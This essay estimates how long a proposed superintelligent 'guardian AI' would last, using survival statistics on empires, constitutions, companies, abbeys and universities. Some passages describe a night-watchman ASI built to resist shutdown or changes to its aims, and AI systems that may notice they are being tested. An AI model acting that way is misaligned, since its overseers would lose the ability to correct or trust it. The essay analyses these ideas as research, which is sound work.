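# What the lifespans of human institutions say about how long a guardian AI would last

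## Guardian AIs and the comparison with human institutions

A guardian AI is a proposed superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of intellectual work) that would hold lasting power and a mandate to protect humanity from catastrophe. Its supporters believe that a single misuse of some technologies, such as engineered pathogens, could end civilisation, leaving no chance to learn from the mistake. They doubt that any human police force could watch the whole world closely enough to prevent such misuse, so they would give the job to a machine.

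Most discussion of a guardian AI concerns whether it would be aligned, meaning whether it would pursue what its makers intended. Even if it would, we don't know how long it would continue to do so, because no guardian AI has a track record. The nearest evidence comes from human institutions, the arrangements of rules and offices that people set up to outlast themselves, such as states, dynasties, constitutions, churches, firms, flood-defence boards and the bodies that look after nuclear waste. Many of these ended long ago, and historians often have a fair idea why.

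Proposals differ in how long a guardian AI should operate. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* describes a machine with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. It would hold off the arrival of vastly superhuman AI, either permanently or until people better understood how to create it safely. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a narrower job for an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The night watchman would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and would block or audit any rival system strong enough to threaten it. It would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders had agreed on in advance. The major powers could amend its duties by consensus, or retire it. This watchman might need to last only some decades, whereas a permanent nanny could never safely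 stop.

### When nothing stands behind the guardian

A successful guardian AI would create what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. The machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise be almost invisible to the people living under it.

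Unlike a state, a singleton has no neighbours. Bostrom notes that when a country stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other countries can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants, share their technology with it, or give its reformers an example to point to. None of this can happen when a singleton goes wrong.

Neighbouring states might rescue a failing state, and they also conquer healthy ones. A singleton has no neighbours, so it avoids one of the major causes of institutional death but has no one to rescue it. It may be less likely to end in any given year, but its end may be much worse because the dangers it was holding back would still be there. A guardian that keeps running and keeps its power but no longer protects anyone has also failed, and for the people relying on it, this is the same as if it had ended.

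### Two starting points, very far apart

A forecast of a guardian AI's lifespan based on human history would be short. Arbesman (2011) found that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, and an article at Resilience reports a recent study in which the average polity (any independent political unit) lasted 201 years.

Reasoning from engineering can lead to a very different estimate of how long a guardian AI would last. The main statement of that view is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Once AGI is available, they argue, people could build institutions out of AI systems that would, with high probability, competently pursue a chosen set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly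 trillions. The goals could be almost anything, from preserving democracy to enforcing a ban on certain weapons.

On this argument, digital storage with error correction would keep a statement of the institution's goals intact, and could even preserve whole minds to judge how the goals apply to a new case. AI systems aligned with those goals would do all the institution's work, so it would never depend on staff with other plans. Copies of everything important, spread around the world, would protect it against local accidents. If it already dominated the world, it could also outnumber and watch anyone who might want to overthrow it.

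The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. It needs only roughly human-level AI, and Finnveden and colleagues leave superintelligence aside, partly because people understand human-level intelligence better. They grant that nobody has solved alignment, but they think that lock-in (a state in which some important feature of the future has become very unlikely to change) requires only an easier version of the problem. A dominant institution could forbid competing AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive to check, and their values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly. They consider this easier problem "likely to be solvable, given enough time and investment". They also assume the institution's dominance. They ask whether an institution that already has uncontested economic and military power could keep it, and they suppose that it might have gained that power because a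 large majority of the world's powers agreed to set it up.

The premise about human-level AI fits guardian proposals badly. Much of the case for keeping AI systems loyal over long periods depends on testers at least as capable as the systems they test, because a weaker tester may not notice that a system has recognized the test. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could avoid this problem by never improving its AI, or reduce it by improving in small steps, with several testers checking each slightly stronger system. The night watchman, however, is supposed to keep improving itself so that everyone else's AI can safely advance too. Copies of a superintelligence could perhaps test one another, but someone would have to decide whether to trust the first one, and decide again after each upgrade. So the argument for millions of years gives more support to a human-level guardian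 that never improves than to the superintelligent one usually proposed.

They regard the parts about storing goals and defending the institution as solid. They are less sure about the part in which AI systems stay faithful to the goals while learning about a changing world. They know of no credible objection to total stability there, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation willing to give up growth and technical progress could simply stagnate. Setting aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they say that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

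That 20% is the probability that such a long-lived society is feasible at all, and doesn't measure how long an ordinary attempt at one would last. Finnveden and colleagues state that their claims are mostly about feasibility rather than likelihood, and they discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to build such an institution. Their claims therefore don't flatly contradict the historians. The 220 years is an average over institutions that people did build, under whatever conditions they faced, while the millions of years are what builders could achieve if they did nearly everything right. A forecast for an actual guardian has to include the chance that its builders fall short.

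### From a lifespan to a forecast

A forecaster who uses the empires' lifespans to estimate how long a guardian AI would last is treating the empires as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the chances of a new one. It is hard to know whether a superintelligence belongs in the same class as ancient empires, but the arithmetic is the same for any class. The tools come from survival analysis, which began with John Graunt's life table of 1662, according to the statistical review *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021).

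Let T be the time at which something ends. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is greater than t. The hazard rate at time t is the chance per unit of time that the thing ends at t, given that it has lasted until t. Demographers call it the force of mortality. Adding up the hazard rate from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and S(t) = e^(−H(t)).

In the simplest case the hazard is a constant, λ, so H(t) = λt and S(t) = e^(−λt). *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that this is the only survival function without memory. Under it, a state that has stood for 500 years has the same chance of surviving the next century as one founded yesterday. The mean lifetime is 1/λ, and the half-life, the time by which half of a large group has ended, is about 0.69/λ. Radioactive atoms decay this way, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of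 AI agents?* (2025) applies the same model to AI systems working on long tasks.

A mean life of 220 years gives a hazard of 1/220, or about 0.45% a year, and a half-life of about 152 years. The table shows the chance of surviving longer periods at this hazard, and the hazard that would give a guardian a 90% chance of lasting through each period.

| Period | Chance of surviving it at 0.45% a year | Yearly hazard for a 90% chance |
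|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 63% | about 0.1% |
| 1,000 years | about 1% | about 0.01% |
| 10,000 years | about 2 in 10^20 | about 0.001% |
| 1 million years | about 1 in 10^1974 | about 0.00001% |

A guardian with a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years would need an annual risk of failure about 430 times lower than that of the empires. Even a temporary guardian would need to do far better than they did, because it would have no backup. At the empires' rate of 0.45% a year, a guardian with a fifty-year term would have about a one in five chance of failing before the term was up.

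The figure of 2 in 10^20 assumes that the guardian's hazard is exactly 0.45%, which nobody knows, so it shouldn't be taken as the real odds. If there is even a 1% chance that the true hazard is a thousand times lower, that possibility alone gives the guardian nearly a 1% chance of reaching 10,000 years, making the original figure negligible by comparison. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that uncertainty about a constant hazard is also enough to make long survival evidence of a longer future.

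The hazard might also fall over time, and for a permanent guardian it has to, because under any constant hazard, however small, the chance of survival eventually goes to zero. *Survival Strategies* (2008) models a falling hazard. If the chance of surviving the first year is p, the second p^b, the third p^(b²) and so on, with b below 1, then each year is safer than the one before. The chance of surviving forever is then p^(1/(1−b)), which is greater than zero. With b = 0.6, it equals the chance of surviving two and a half years at the first year's risk.

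Finnveden and colleagues suggest something similar, that an institution could start with enough stability for a few decades and use that time to make itself stable for a few more centuries. If a guardian starts with the empires' hazard of 0.45% a year and halves it every century, it has a 40% chance of never failing. But if it also faces a constant risk of 0.001% a year that it cannot reduce, its chance of reaching a million years drops to about 2 in 100,000. *Survival Strategies* makes the same point about backup copies of data. Adding an independent copy every year makes losing all of them less and less likely, unless there is a steady risk of an event that destroys every copy at once.

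### Which causes of death carry over

Several things could end a state at any given time, and whichever happens first ends it. Statisticians call these competing risks. Their hazards add up, so the 0.45% is the total for conquest, civil war, failed successions and everything else that ended the empires. A better forecast for a guardian AI would split this total by cause and leave out the causes that could not happen to it.

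Finnveden and colleagues discuss reasons why governments have fallen (foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within) and argue that each could stop applying in a world with AGI. They don't claim that the list is complete, but offer it as a reason not to treat past instability as strong evidence that stability is impossible. This modest conclusion seems right.

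Some causes of institutional failure require members who are mortal, self-interested or disloyal, while others require only a large organisation in a changing world. A succession crisis requires a leader who dies, and AI systems need not die. A palace coup requires guards who would rather serve somebody else. But a rule written for one set of circumstances can do harm in another no matter who applies it, and loyal staff may apply it more faithfully. Conquest requires a rival, and a singleton by definition has none that it cannot handle. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would share the rigidity and inefficiency of large human bureaucracies, or their habit of expanding their own powers. Whether it might share each fault depends on whether that fault comes from the people in the bureaucracy or from its size and task.

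A guardian's chance of lasting 10,000 years depends heavily on how much of the empires' hazard also applies to it. If nine-tenths of that hazard came from causes that cannot affect a guardian, the remaining 0.045% a year would leave it only a 1% chance. Removing 99% of the hazard raises the chance to 63%, and reaching 90% requires removing about 99.8%. A guardian might handle the remaining causes better than any empire did, which would reduce the hazard further, but it might also face causes that no empire had. The main uncertainty that Finnveden and colleagues mention about defending a dominant institution is cybersecurity, because a hack might cause worldwide damage where power is highly centralised, while the same hack would do much less in a world with many separate powers.

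## How long states and empires have lasted

The figure of 0.45% a year is based on a small sample and on the assumption that an empire's risk of ending does not change with age. Researchers have since assembled much larger collections of states that have ended. They find similar average lifespans, mostly between 200 and 300 years, but disagree about whether an old state is at greater risk of ending than a young one.

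### Evidence for a constant risk

Arbesman took his 41 empires, which date from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, from lists that the political scientist Rein Taagepera published in the 1970s. He fitted their lifespans with an exponential curve, which assumes a constant hazard, and estimated that hazard at 0.46 per century. He chose this curve partly for its simplicity, since the others he considered have more parameters and he saw no reason to use one without a tested theory of how empires fall. With only 41 cases, he had little chance of noticing if the hazard was not constant.

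Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, tested the same curve on 168 empires, from Elam and Akkad in the third millennium BCE to the Third Reich. He counted as an empire any polity that could enforce its laws and ruled at least one subordinate polity. The empires lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210. Both the median and the spread are close to what an exponential curve with that average would produce. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and predicted lifespans, gave a p-value of 0.71, meaning that if the risk were constant, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 71% of the time.

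Ciliberti points out that the data give no significant evidence against a constant risk, but that this doesn't prove the risk is constant. The test is also weaker than it looks, because he set the curve's average from the same lifespans he tested it on, which makes a close match easier to get, and he didn't check whether a curve with rising risk would fit better.

Ciliberti attributes the constant risk to competition. An empire adapts over the centuries, but its rivals adapt too, so it is no safer than before. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect. A singleton has no such rivals, so if Ciliberti is right about the cause, the constant risk he describes is little evidence of how a guardian AI would age.

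He also tracked each empire's size by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to about one and a half times their starting size and stayed that size until they ended. Longer-lived empires shrank in their later years but were still large when they collapsed. People who depended on one of these empires could have learned very little from its size about how much longer it would last.

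### Evidence that states age

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Their main data came from MOROS. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes building it from Taagepera's lists, an encyclopedia of empires and several other databases.

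Kemp and his colleagues analysed 324 states from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE, according to Bangladesh Post's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), a reprint of Kemp's BBC article about the study. They found a similar pattern in 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. The pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. Where historians disagreed about when a state began or ended, they used both the upper and the lower estimates.

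States age much less severely than people do. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so very few people live past 100. A state's risk of ending stops rising after about two centuries, so a few states last far longer than average. In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer reports that states with different constitutional forms had very similar chances of survival. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes the right constitution would make a guardian last, although premodern states had a fairly narrow range of constitutions.

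Scheffer and colleagues suggest four processes that could weaken a state over two centuries: environmental degradation, increasing complexity, growing inequality, and extractive institutions, through which a few people take wealth from everyone else. Kemp's BBC article adds conflict within the elite, and disease and violence in crowded cities. According to Noema's *Humanity’s Endgame*, Kemp argues in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that the features that make a state look strong, such as autocracy and social complexity, hide its weaknesses. These are all hypotheses, because a list of start and end dates can show that risk rises with age but not why.

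Some separate evidence suggests that societies weaken before they collapse. A system approaching a tipping point often takes longer and longer to recover from disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. They have found it among the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American south-west, whose populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks just before a collapse. The Pueblo cycles of growth and decline lasted about two centuries on average, which fits the pattern in MOROS. But these were farming societies rather than states, and Scheffer acknowledges that comparable data don't exist for most premodern states.

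### What each pattern implies for an old state

A constant risk and a rising risk can give the same average lifespan but very different forecasts. The table compares a constant risk of 1 in 220 a year with two invented patterns in which the yearly risk starts at 0.2% and climbs in a straight line to 0.6% at age 200. In one pattern the risk then stays at 0.6%, and in the other it keeps climbing at the same pace. The average lifespan is between 200 and 225 years in every row.

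| Yearly risk of ending | Chance that a new state lasts 100 years | Chance that a 500-year-old state lasts 100 more | Chance that a 500-year-old state lasts 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 63% | 63% | about 1% |
| Rises for 200 years, then stays level | 74% | 55% | about 0.25% |
| Keeps rising | 74% | 27% | about 3 in 10 billion |

The finding of Scheffer and colleagues is mildly good news for a guardian with a fifty-year term. If its risk followed the levelling pattern in the table, it would have about a 12% chance of failing before its term ended, compared with 20% at a constant risk. Scheffer and colleagues call this a "benefit of youth" that fades over about 200 years, in a passage that Resilience quotes. For a permanent guardian, the two findings are about equally bad, because the risk doesn't fall towards zero in either.

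The levelling-off may also be misleading about any single state. If some states are sturdier than others, the fragile ones tend to end first, so the average risk among the survivors can stop rising even while each survivor keeps getting weaker. An overall rate can hide ageing completely. Haywood found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that Chinese emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate for over two thousand years, although the emperors were growing older. Forecasting how long one guardian would last requires knowing how an individual's risk changes with age, which these population-level studies don't measure.

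### Why the studies disagree

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. At the constant risk in the table, about 8 of Arbesman's 41 empires should have ended before they were 50 years old. With the levelling pattern, about 5 should have, and a difference of 3 could easily be chance. Among 324 states, the expected numbers are about 66 and 38, and chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. So Arbesman's data are compatible with the ageing that Scheffer and colleagues found, but he had too few empires to detect it.

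This doesn't explain Ciliberti's result so well, because 168 empires should be enough to show some sign of ageing. But his sample differs from MOROS in other ways. He included only empires, and he continued past 1800, when three of the four shortest-lived empires he names appeared. He also kept some very long-lived polities that Kemp left out. Elam, which lasted about 2,000 years, and Venice, which lasted just over 1,000, are among Ciliberti's five longest cases. Both are among the 30 polities Kemp excluded because their dates were too uncertain or they might not qualify as states. Leaving out polities like these makes old states look more likely to end than they were.

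Many short-lived states may be missing from every database, because a kingdom that fell after fifteen years may have left no inscriptions or coins. Kemp also required that a state's authority not depend on its ruler's charisma, which may exclude a conqueror's realm that broke up when he died. Omitting these early failures makes young states look safer than they were, so states could appear to age even if they did not. Seshat offers only a limited check, because Kemp drew on it to build MOROS and the two samples overlap.

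Chinese history shows how small samples can mislead. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BCE and 1912 CE whose lifespans followed a power law, which would mean a dynasty became less likely to end as it aged. But Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, describes an upper limit of about 300 years on Chinese dynasties over the past two millennia, which would mean the risk rose sharply as they neared that age. With so few dynasties, a few unusually long or short ones can change which curve fits best.

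The 201-year average that Resilience reports has its own selection problem. It comes from a database of more than 168 historical crises, so it describes polities that went through a crisis. Polities that avoided one might have lasted longer.

### Larger states and modern regimes

A guardian AI would have far more power than any ancient kingdom, so it matters whether powerful states outlast weak ones. Bennett, Mutch and colleagues (2025), in *Cliopatria*, mapped more than 1,600 political entities from 3400 BCE to 2024 CE. They compared size with lifespan for nearly 700 that had covered at least 100,000 square kilometres and lasted at least 50 years. The largest states became much larger after 500 BCE, and a few passed 20 million square kilometres after 1500 CE, but lifespans did not increase with size. Most of the states they compared, including the largest, lasted just a few centuries.

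Some of the largest states, such as Canada and the United States, still exist, so their full lifespans are unknown. Even so, having more territory seems to have extended states' lifespans very little. This is only weak evidence against the argument of Finnveden and colleagues that a dominant institution could last for millions of years, because no state in the data was dominant in their sense. The British Empire, the largest of all, covered a little over a quarter of the world's land outside Antarctica at its peak around 1920, and it had powerful rivals throughout its history.

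Modern states might also behave differently from ancient ones. Scheffer and colleagues stopped at 1800, partly because many recent states still exist and partly because they think the dynamics have changed. The second reason is more important, because survival analysis can include a state that still exists by treating its current age as a minimum lifespan. Scheffer thinks modern technology and international economic cooperation may make states more stable, and says it is unclear whether today's states will follow the 200-year pattern.

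In *Cliophysics*, Cherif and Barley (2010) studied modern regimes. A regime is the way a country governs itself, and it can change while the country survives. They used Polity IV, a data set that scores how democratic or autocratic each country is. Between 1946 and 2008, autocracies and democracies each lasted a little over 10 years on average, and regimes between the two lasted about 5 years. They then estimated a separate risk curve for each of 48 African countries.

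In about a quarter of these countries, the curve was shaped like a bathtub, high at first, then low and flat, then rising again. Engineers see this shape in machines, where faulty parts fail early and worn parts fail late. Cherif and Barley suggest that a new regime faces unrest until it wins over or sidelines its opponents, and that the risk climbs again later as the regime loses legitimacy. In about half of the countries, the risk rose to a peak and then fell.

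The curves for individual countries are not very reliable. Cherif and Barley fitted a curve with three adjustable parameters to each country, but if regimes last 5 to 11 years on average, a country has time for only about 6 to 12 of them in 62 years. The possibility of a dangerous early period still matters for a guardian AI, though. Data on ancient states would probably miss such a period, because states that failed within a few years are the most likely to be missing from the record. A new guardian might therefore face a higher risk in its first years than the "benefit of youth" suggests.

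### Deciding when a state has died

All these results depend on when researchers count a state as having ended. Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that coercively extract resources from the population of a territory and impose rules on it. He uses the end dates that experts commonly accept, but notes that experts often don't define what they mean by the end of a state.

As a result, the endings in MOROS range from minor to catastrophic. In Mycenaean Greece, government, writing and monumental building disappeared for a long time, and the population fell. In China, a warlord or a coup might replace one ruling family with another while much of the administration carried on. Kemp also counts Rome's change from republic to empire as the end of one state and the start of another. A Writers Festival listing for his book *Goliath's Curse* mentions "over 400 civilisation collapses".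 But CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts MOROS, warns users that many of the endings in MOROS were not collapses, and that they shouldn't confuse states with civilisations.

The Roman Empire's lifespan depends heavily on which event counts as its end. Counting from Augustus in 27 BCE, it lasted 502 years if it ended when the last western emperor fell in 476 CE, 1,230 years if it ended when crusaders sacked Constantinople in 1204, and 1,479 years if it ended when the Ottomans took the city in 1453. John Glubb, a British general who wrote about the lifespans of empires, dated its end to the death of Marcus Aurelius in 180 CE, which gives 206 years. Isegoria's *The Lives of Empires* reproduces his notes, in which he grants that the empire survived in name for more than a century afterwards, but in constant disorder. In a sample of 41 empires, moving Rome's end from 476 to 1453 would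 raise the average lifespan by about 24 years.

Researchers don't always count states the same way from one region to another. Ciliberti counts the Roman Empire and the Byzantine Empire as one entity each, even though both changed dynasty many times, but he counts every Chinese dynasty as a separate empire. Seshat begins a new polity at each major political and social realignment, so it divides the Kingdom of France between Charlemagne and Louis XIV into eight polities, or about one every 120 years. Cliopatria has separate entries for the Tsardom of Russia, the Russian Empire, the Soviet Union and the Russian Federation. Counting France and Russia as one state each would give far longer lifespans for the same history.

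A stricter rule can remove some of this inconsistency. In one version of MOROS, a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Under this rule, Augustus didn't end the Roman state by taking it over, and a palace coup didn't end the Chinese one. Some cases remain difficult. The crusaders and their successors held Constantinople for 57 years from 1204, while a Byzantine court in exile ruled from Nicaea and then recaptured the city. Whether the Byzantine state ended in 1204 depends on whether that court counts as the same state.

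People relying on a guardian AI would care most about whether it still protected them. A coup that left the courts and granaries working would not count as a failure by that standard, so the full list in MOROS probably overstates the relevant risk. CSER intends to separate collapses from milder endings in future versions. If only a quarter of the endings left people unprotected, the empires' risk of 0.45% a year would fall to about 0.11%, and the average time to failure would rise to 880 years. Even then, a guardian would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

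A state's end date can also hide earlier failures to protect its people. The Byzantine state lost large territories to the Islamic caliphates in the seventh century and could no longer defend the people who lived there, but a historian who dates its end to 1453 counts it as surviving for another 800 years.

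## How long constitutions, churches and firms have lasted

A guardian AI would work from a written mandate setting out what it must protect and what it may not do. A national constitution does a similar job for a government, and constitutions have lasted much less time than states. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton tried to record every constitution adopted by an independent state between 1789 and 2006, except the United Kingdom's. They found 792, with an average lifespan of 17 years. Half had ended by age 18. About 7% lasted less than two years, and only 19% reached 50. Their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a similar median lifespan of 19 years.

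They counted a constitution as ended when a country suspended it or replaced it without following its rules for amendment. Replacement usually changed a lot. Across 92 features of the text, the correlation between a new constitution and the one before it was 0.53, compared with 0.98 for a constitution before and after a year of amendments. But constitutions and kinds of government didn't always change together. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards and remained authoritarian throughout, while Chile kept General Pinochet's 1980 constitution, heavily amended, after it returned to democracy.

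Constitutions were most likely to be replaced at around ages 10 and 35, and started to get safer only as they approached 50. Too few lasted past 50 to give a good estimate of the risk at older ages. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, found that just 14 of more than 900 constitutions had lasted 100 years, although many had been adopted less than a century earlier. Of the 37 that states adopted between 1789 and 1814, only the American and Norwegian ones survive.

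### Why some constitutions last longer

Elkins and colleagues trace the end of most constitutions to a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows. Such a leader can give up, change the constitution legally, or override it. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from winning re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Wars and other crises make overriding more tempting, but Elkins and colleagues found that more than half of constitutions survived even major crises. An aligned guardian AI wouldn't want more power than its mandate gave it, so this threat would come only from people who tried to take control of it.

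They also looked for design features that might protect a constitution, and in their later work settled on inclusion, specificity and flexibility. Inclusion means that many citizens and groups take part in making the constitution and in political life under it, so they know what is in it and will defend it together. Constitutions ratified by the public lasted longer in democracies, but not in autocracies, where a referendum may be a formality.

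Specificity is the amount of detail in a constitution. Elkins and colleagues found long constitutions slightly more durable than short ones, although they had expected the long ones to be brittle. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that negotiators who can agree on details must already trust each other, and that detail makes the rules clearer in a crisis. That may be right, but it explains a result that contradicted the original prediction, so it needs a fresh test.

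Flexibility, or how easily a country can amend or reinterpret its constitution, had one of the largest effects on how long the constitution lasted. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Norway has amended its constitution 316 times since 1814, in 67 different years, and used the amendments to turn a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary system.

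Part of this effect comes from how a constitution's death is defined in the data. If a country rewrites its constitution through the amendment procedure, the old one still counts as alive, however much it changes. South Korea has had six republics, each with a complete constitutional overhaul, but it made all these changes formally as amendments. Flexible constitutions therefore last longer as legal documents, though their rules may not last any longer.

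The United States has the oldest constitution in the data, though it has little of any of the three features. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), a chapter of the book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, compares it with Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 while smoking and eating about two pounds of chocolate a week. One exception doesn't refute a statistical pattern, but it shows how poorly the three features can predict the lifespan of a single case, such as a guardian AI.

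The findings on flexibility still raise a problem for the proposed night-watchman ASI, whose duties the major powers could change only by consensus. Amending a national constitution most commonly requires a two-thirds vote in the legislature. A country that finds its constitution too hard to amend can replace it, but the night watchman would resist having its mandate replaced. The mandate might survive because people who needed to change it could not.

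More recent data suggest that constitutions now last longer in some regions. In *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, Brian Christopher Jones (2025) used records from the Comparative Constitutions Project, which grew out of the work of Elkins and colleagues. He found that 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada had lasted 43 years on average, counting those still in force at their current age. The average would be about 40 years without the United Kingdom, whose unwritten constitution he dates to 1689. France's 13 constitutions before 1945 averaged about 12 years, and its two since then have averaged almost 40.

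This seems to contradict Elkins and colleagues, who found that the average lifespan of constitutions fell from 21 years before the end of the First World War to 12 years afterwards. Much of the difference is probably because Jones leaves out Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, where new states wrote many of the constitutions of the past 80 years. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *CCP Data* (2026) extends the chronology of constitutional changes through 2025, which would allow a new worldwide estimate of lifespans.

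### Companies and very old firms

Companies die even faster than constitutions. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied 26,561 companies traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in Standard & Poor's Compustat database, and dead when it stopped. In every business sector, about half died within a decade. Estimates of the half-life ranged from 7 to 12 years, depending mainly on how the method treated companies still alive when the data ended.

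A company's risk of death hardly depended on its age. Business scholars had proposed that young firms are at risk because they lack experience and relationships, and old ones because they accumulate rules or become too specialised for a changed market. Daepp and colleagues found that these effects were small or cancelled out. Slightly fewer companies died in their first few years than a constant risk would predict, and they suggest that the money a company raises when it joins the stock market protects it for a while. Their sample also leaves out any firm that failed before reaching the market.

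Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of these companies' deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. Counting just that 8% would reduce the yearly risk from about 7% to about 0.5%, close to the 0.45% for ancient empires. This probably underestimates business failure, because another 28% of the deaths are listed only as "other", and a struggling company may find a buyer before it goes bankrupt. As with states, the choice of which endings to count can change the estimate about tenfold.

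A few firms have lasted too long for the constant risk to apply to them. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies each faced a risk of 10% a year, about 4,500 would reach 100 years and none would reach 200. With their half-life of ten years instead, about 95 would reach 200, but none would come near 500. Yet several firms have lasted for centuries, especially in Japan and Europe. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese family firm that built temples, traced its founding to 578 CE. It went into liquidation in 2006, when the Takamatsu Corporation bought its assets.

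Firms such as Kongo Gumi may belong to a more durable group that a sample of modern listed companies can't reveal. The American data contain a hint of such a group. To fit the deaths well, Daepp and colleagues had to use a curve that levels off with about 7.5% of companies still alive, and they say that more companies may have extremely long lives than a constant risk of death would allow. But their data cover only 60 years, so they can't tell whether those companies would last for centuries or a few more decades. Lists of the oldest firms don't settle this either, because they omit similar firms that failed.

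### Benedictine abbeys and the Catholic Church

*The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers all 133 known Benedictine abbeys in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland, including those that failed. The abbeys had lasted 604 years on average by 2008. For a stricter count, Rost and colleagues ignored the years before 1000 CE, subtracted temporary closures, and treated an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two. This gave 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years, about twice that of Arbesman's empires.

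They also worked out how each abbey ended:

| What happened to the abbey | Share of the 150 foundations |
|---|---|
| Closed by outside forces | 53% |
| Mismanagement | 13% |
| Failure of control, including hostile takeover | 7% |
| Became a collegiate church | 6% |
| Closed voluntarily | 4% |
| Still existed in 2008 | 17% |

Most of the outside closures came during the sixteenth-century Reformation and the early nineteenth-century secularisation, when governments seized church property. Mismanagement usually combined poor discipline, debt and a shortage of recruits. Rost and colleagues count conversion to a collegiate church as an internal failure because clergy there could own private property, which was often why the abbey converted. Altogether, internal failures ended 26% of the abbeys.

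Dividing the number of abbeys that closed by the total years all the abbeys existed gives a closure risk of about 0.18% a year. Internal failures account for about 0.06 percentage points of that. An abbey that faced only internal failures would have had a 56% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only about a 0.3% chance of lasting 10,000.

Internal and outside causes are hard to separate because, as Rost and colleagues acknowledge, an abbey's wealth or bad reputation may have encouraged governments to close it. They also take the lack of internal failures since 1862 as a sign that abbeys have learned to govern themselves well, but secularisation had left few abbeys to fail. If about 25 existed throughout that period, the long-run rate would predict only two internal failures by 2008, so seeing none could easily be luck.

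The outside closures were also clustered in time, which the yearly average doesn't show. The Reformation and secularisation each closed many abbeys within a few decades, after centuries in which outside forces had closed far fewer. An observer in 1500 who estimated the risk of closure from the previous 500 years would have put it far too low. Having many separate abbeys gave the order little protection, because one political change could threaten all of them.

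The Catholic Church is probably the longest-lived large organisation in the world. It is nearly 2,000 years old by its own account, and somewhat younger if dated from the first clear evidence of a single bishop governing the church in Rome. Its bishops still ordain their successors, with the bishop of Rome at their head. It still uses the same core scriptures, a creed from the fourth century, and the rites of baptism and the Eucharist.

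Much else in the Catholic Church has changed. Cardinals gained the leading role in choosing popes only in 1059. The popes ruled a large part of central Italy for over a thousand years but had lost it by 1870. Most parishes stopped holding Mass in Latin in the 1960s. The Benedictines have a similar history on a smaller scale. According to Rost and colleagues, the order's main offices date from the first millennium and have hardly changed, but its members have argued repeatedly about daily routine, education and private property. Each time they departed from the Rule of St Benedict, a short book of instructions for communal life, they later returned to it.

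The Church survived, but with enormous losses. It separated from the Eastern churches, a split conventionally dated to 1054, and lost much of northern Europe during the Reformation. A church can lose a third of its members and carry on with the rest, but if a guardian AI lost control of a third of the world, someone there could release an engineered pathogen that spread to everyone else.

### Universities and Clark Kerr's count

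Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, made the well-known claim that most of the Western institutions that date from before 1520 and survive intact are universities. *Uniquely Universal*, from Higher Education Strategy Associates, gives his count as 75 institutions, 60 of them universities. Another common version gives about 85 institutions, 70 of them universities. Both versions count only survivors, so they don't show how many universities closed.

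The University of Oxford's *University foundations in Europe, 1400-1800* gives some of the missing numbers. Of the roughly 50 universities founded by 1400, 32 were still active that year. Another 13 opened by 1450, 21 more by 1500, and 28 more by 1550. If the last group opened at a steady pace, at most about 77 universities were active in 1520. Kerr's 60 survivors would then be 78% of them, which implies a risk of about 0.05% a year over five centuries. With 70 survivors, the risk would be about 0.02% a year.

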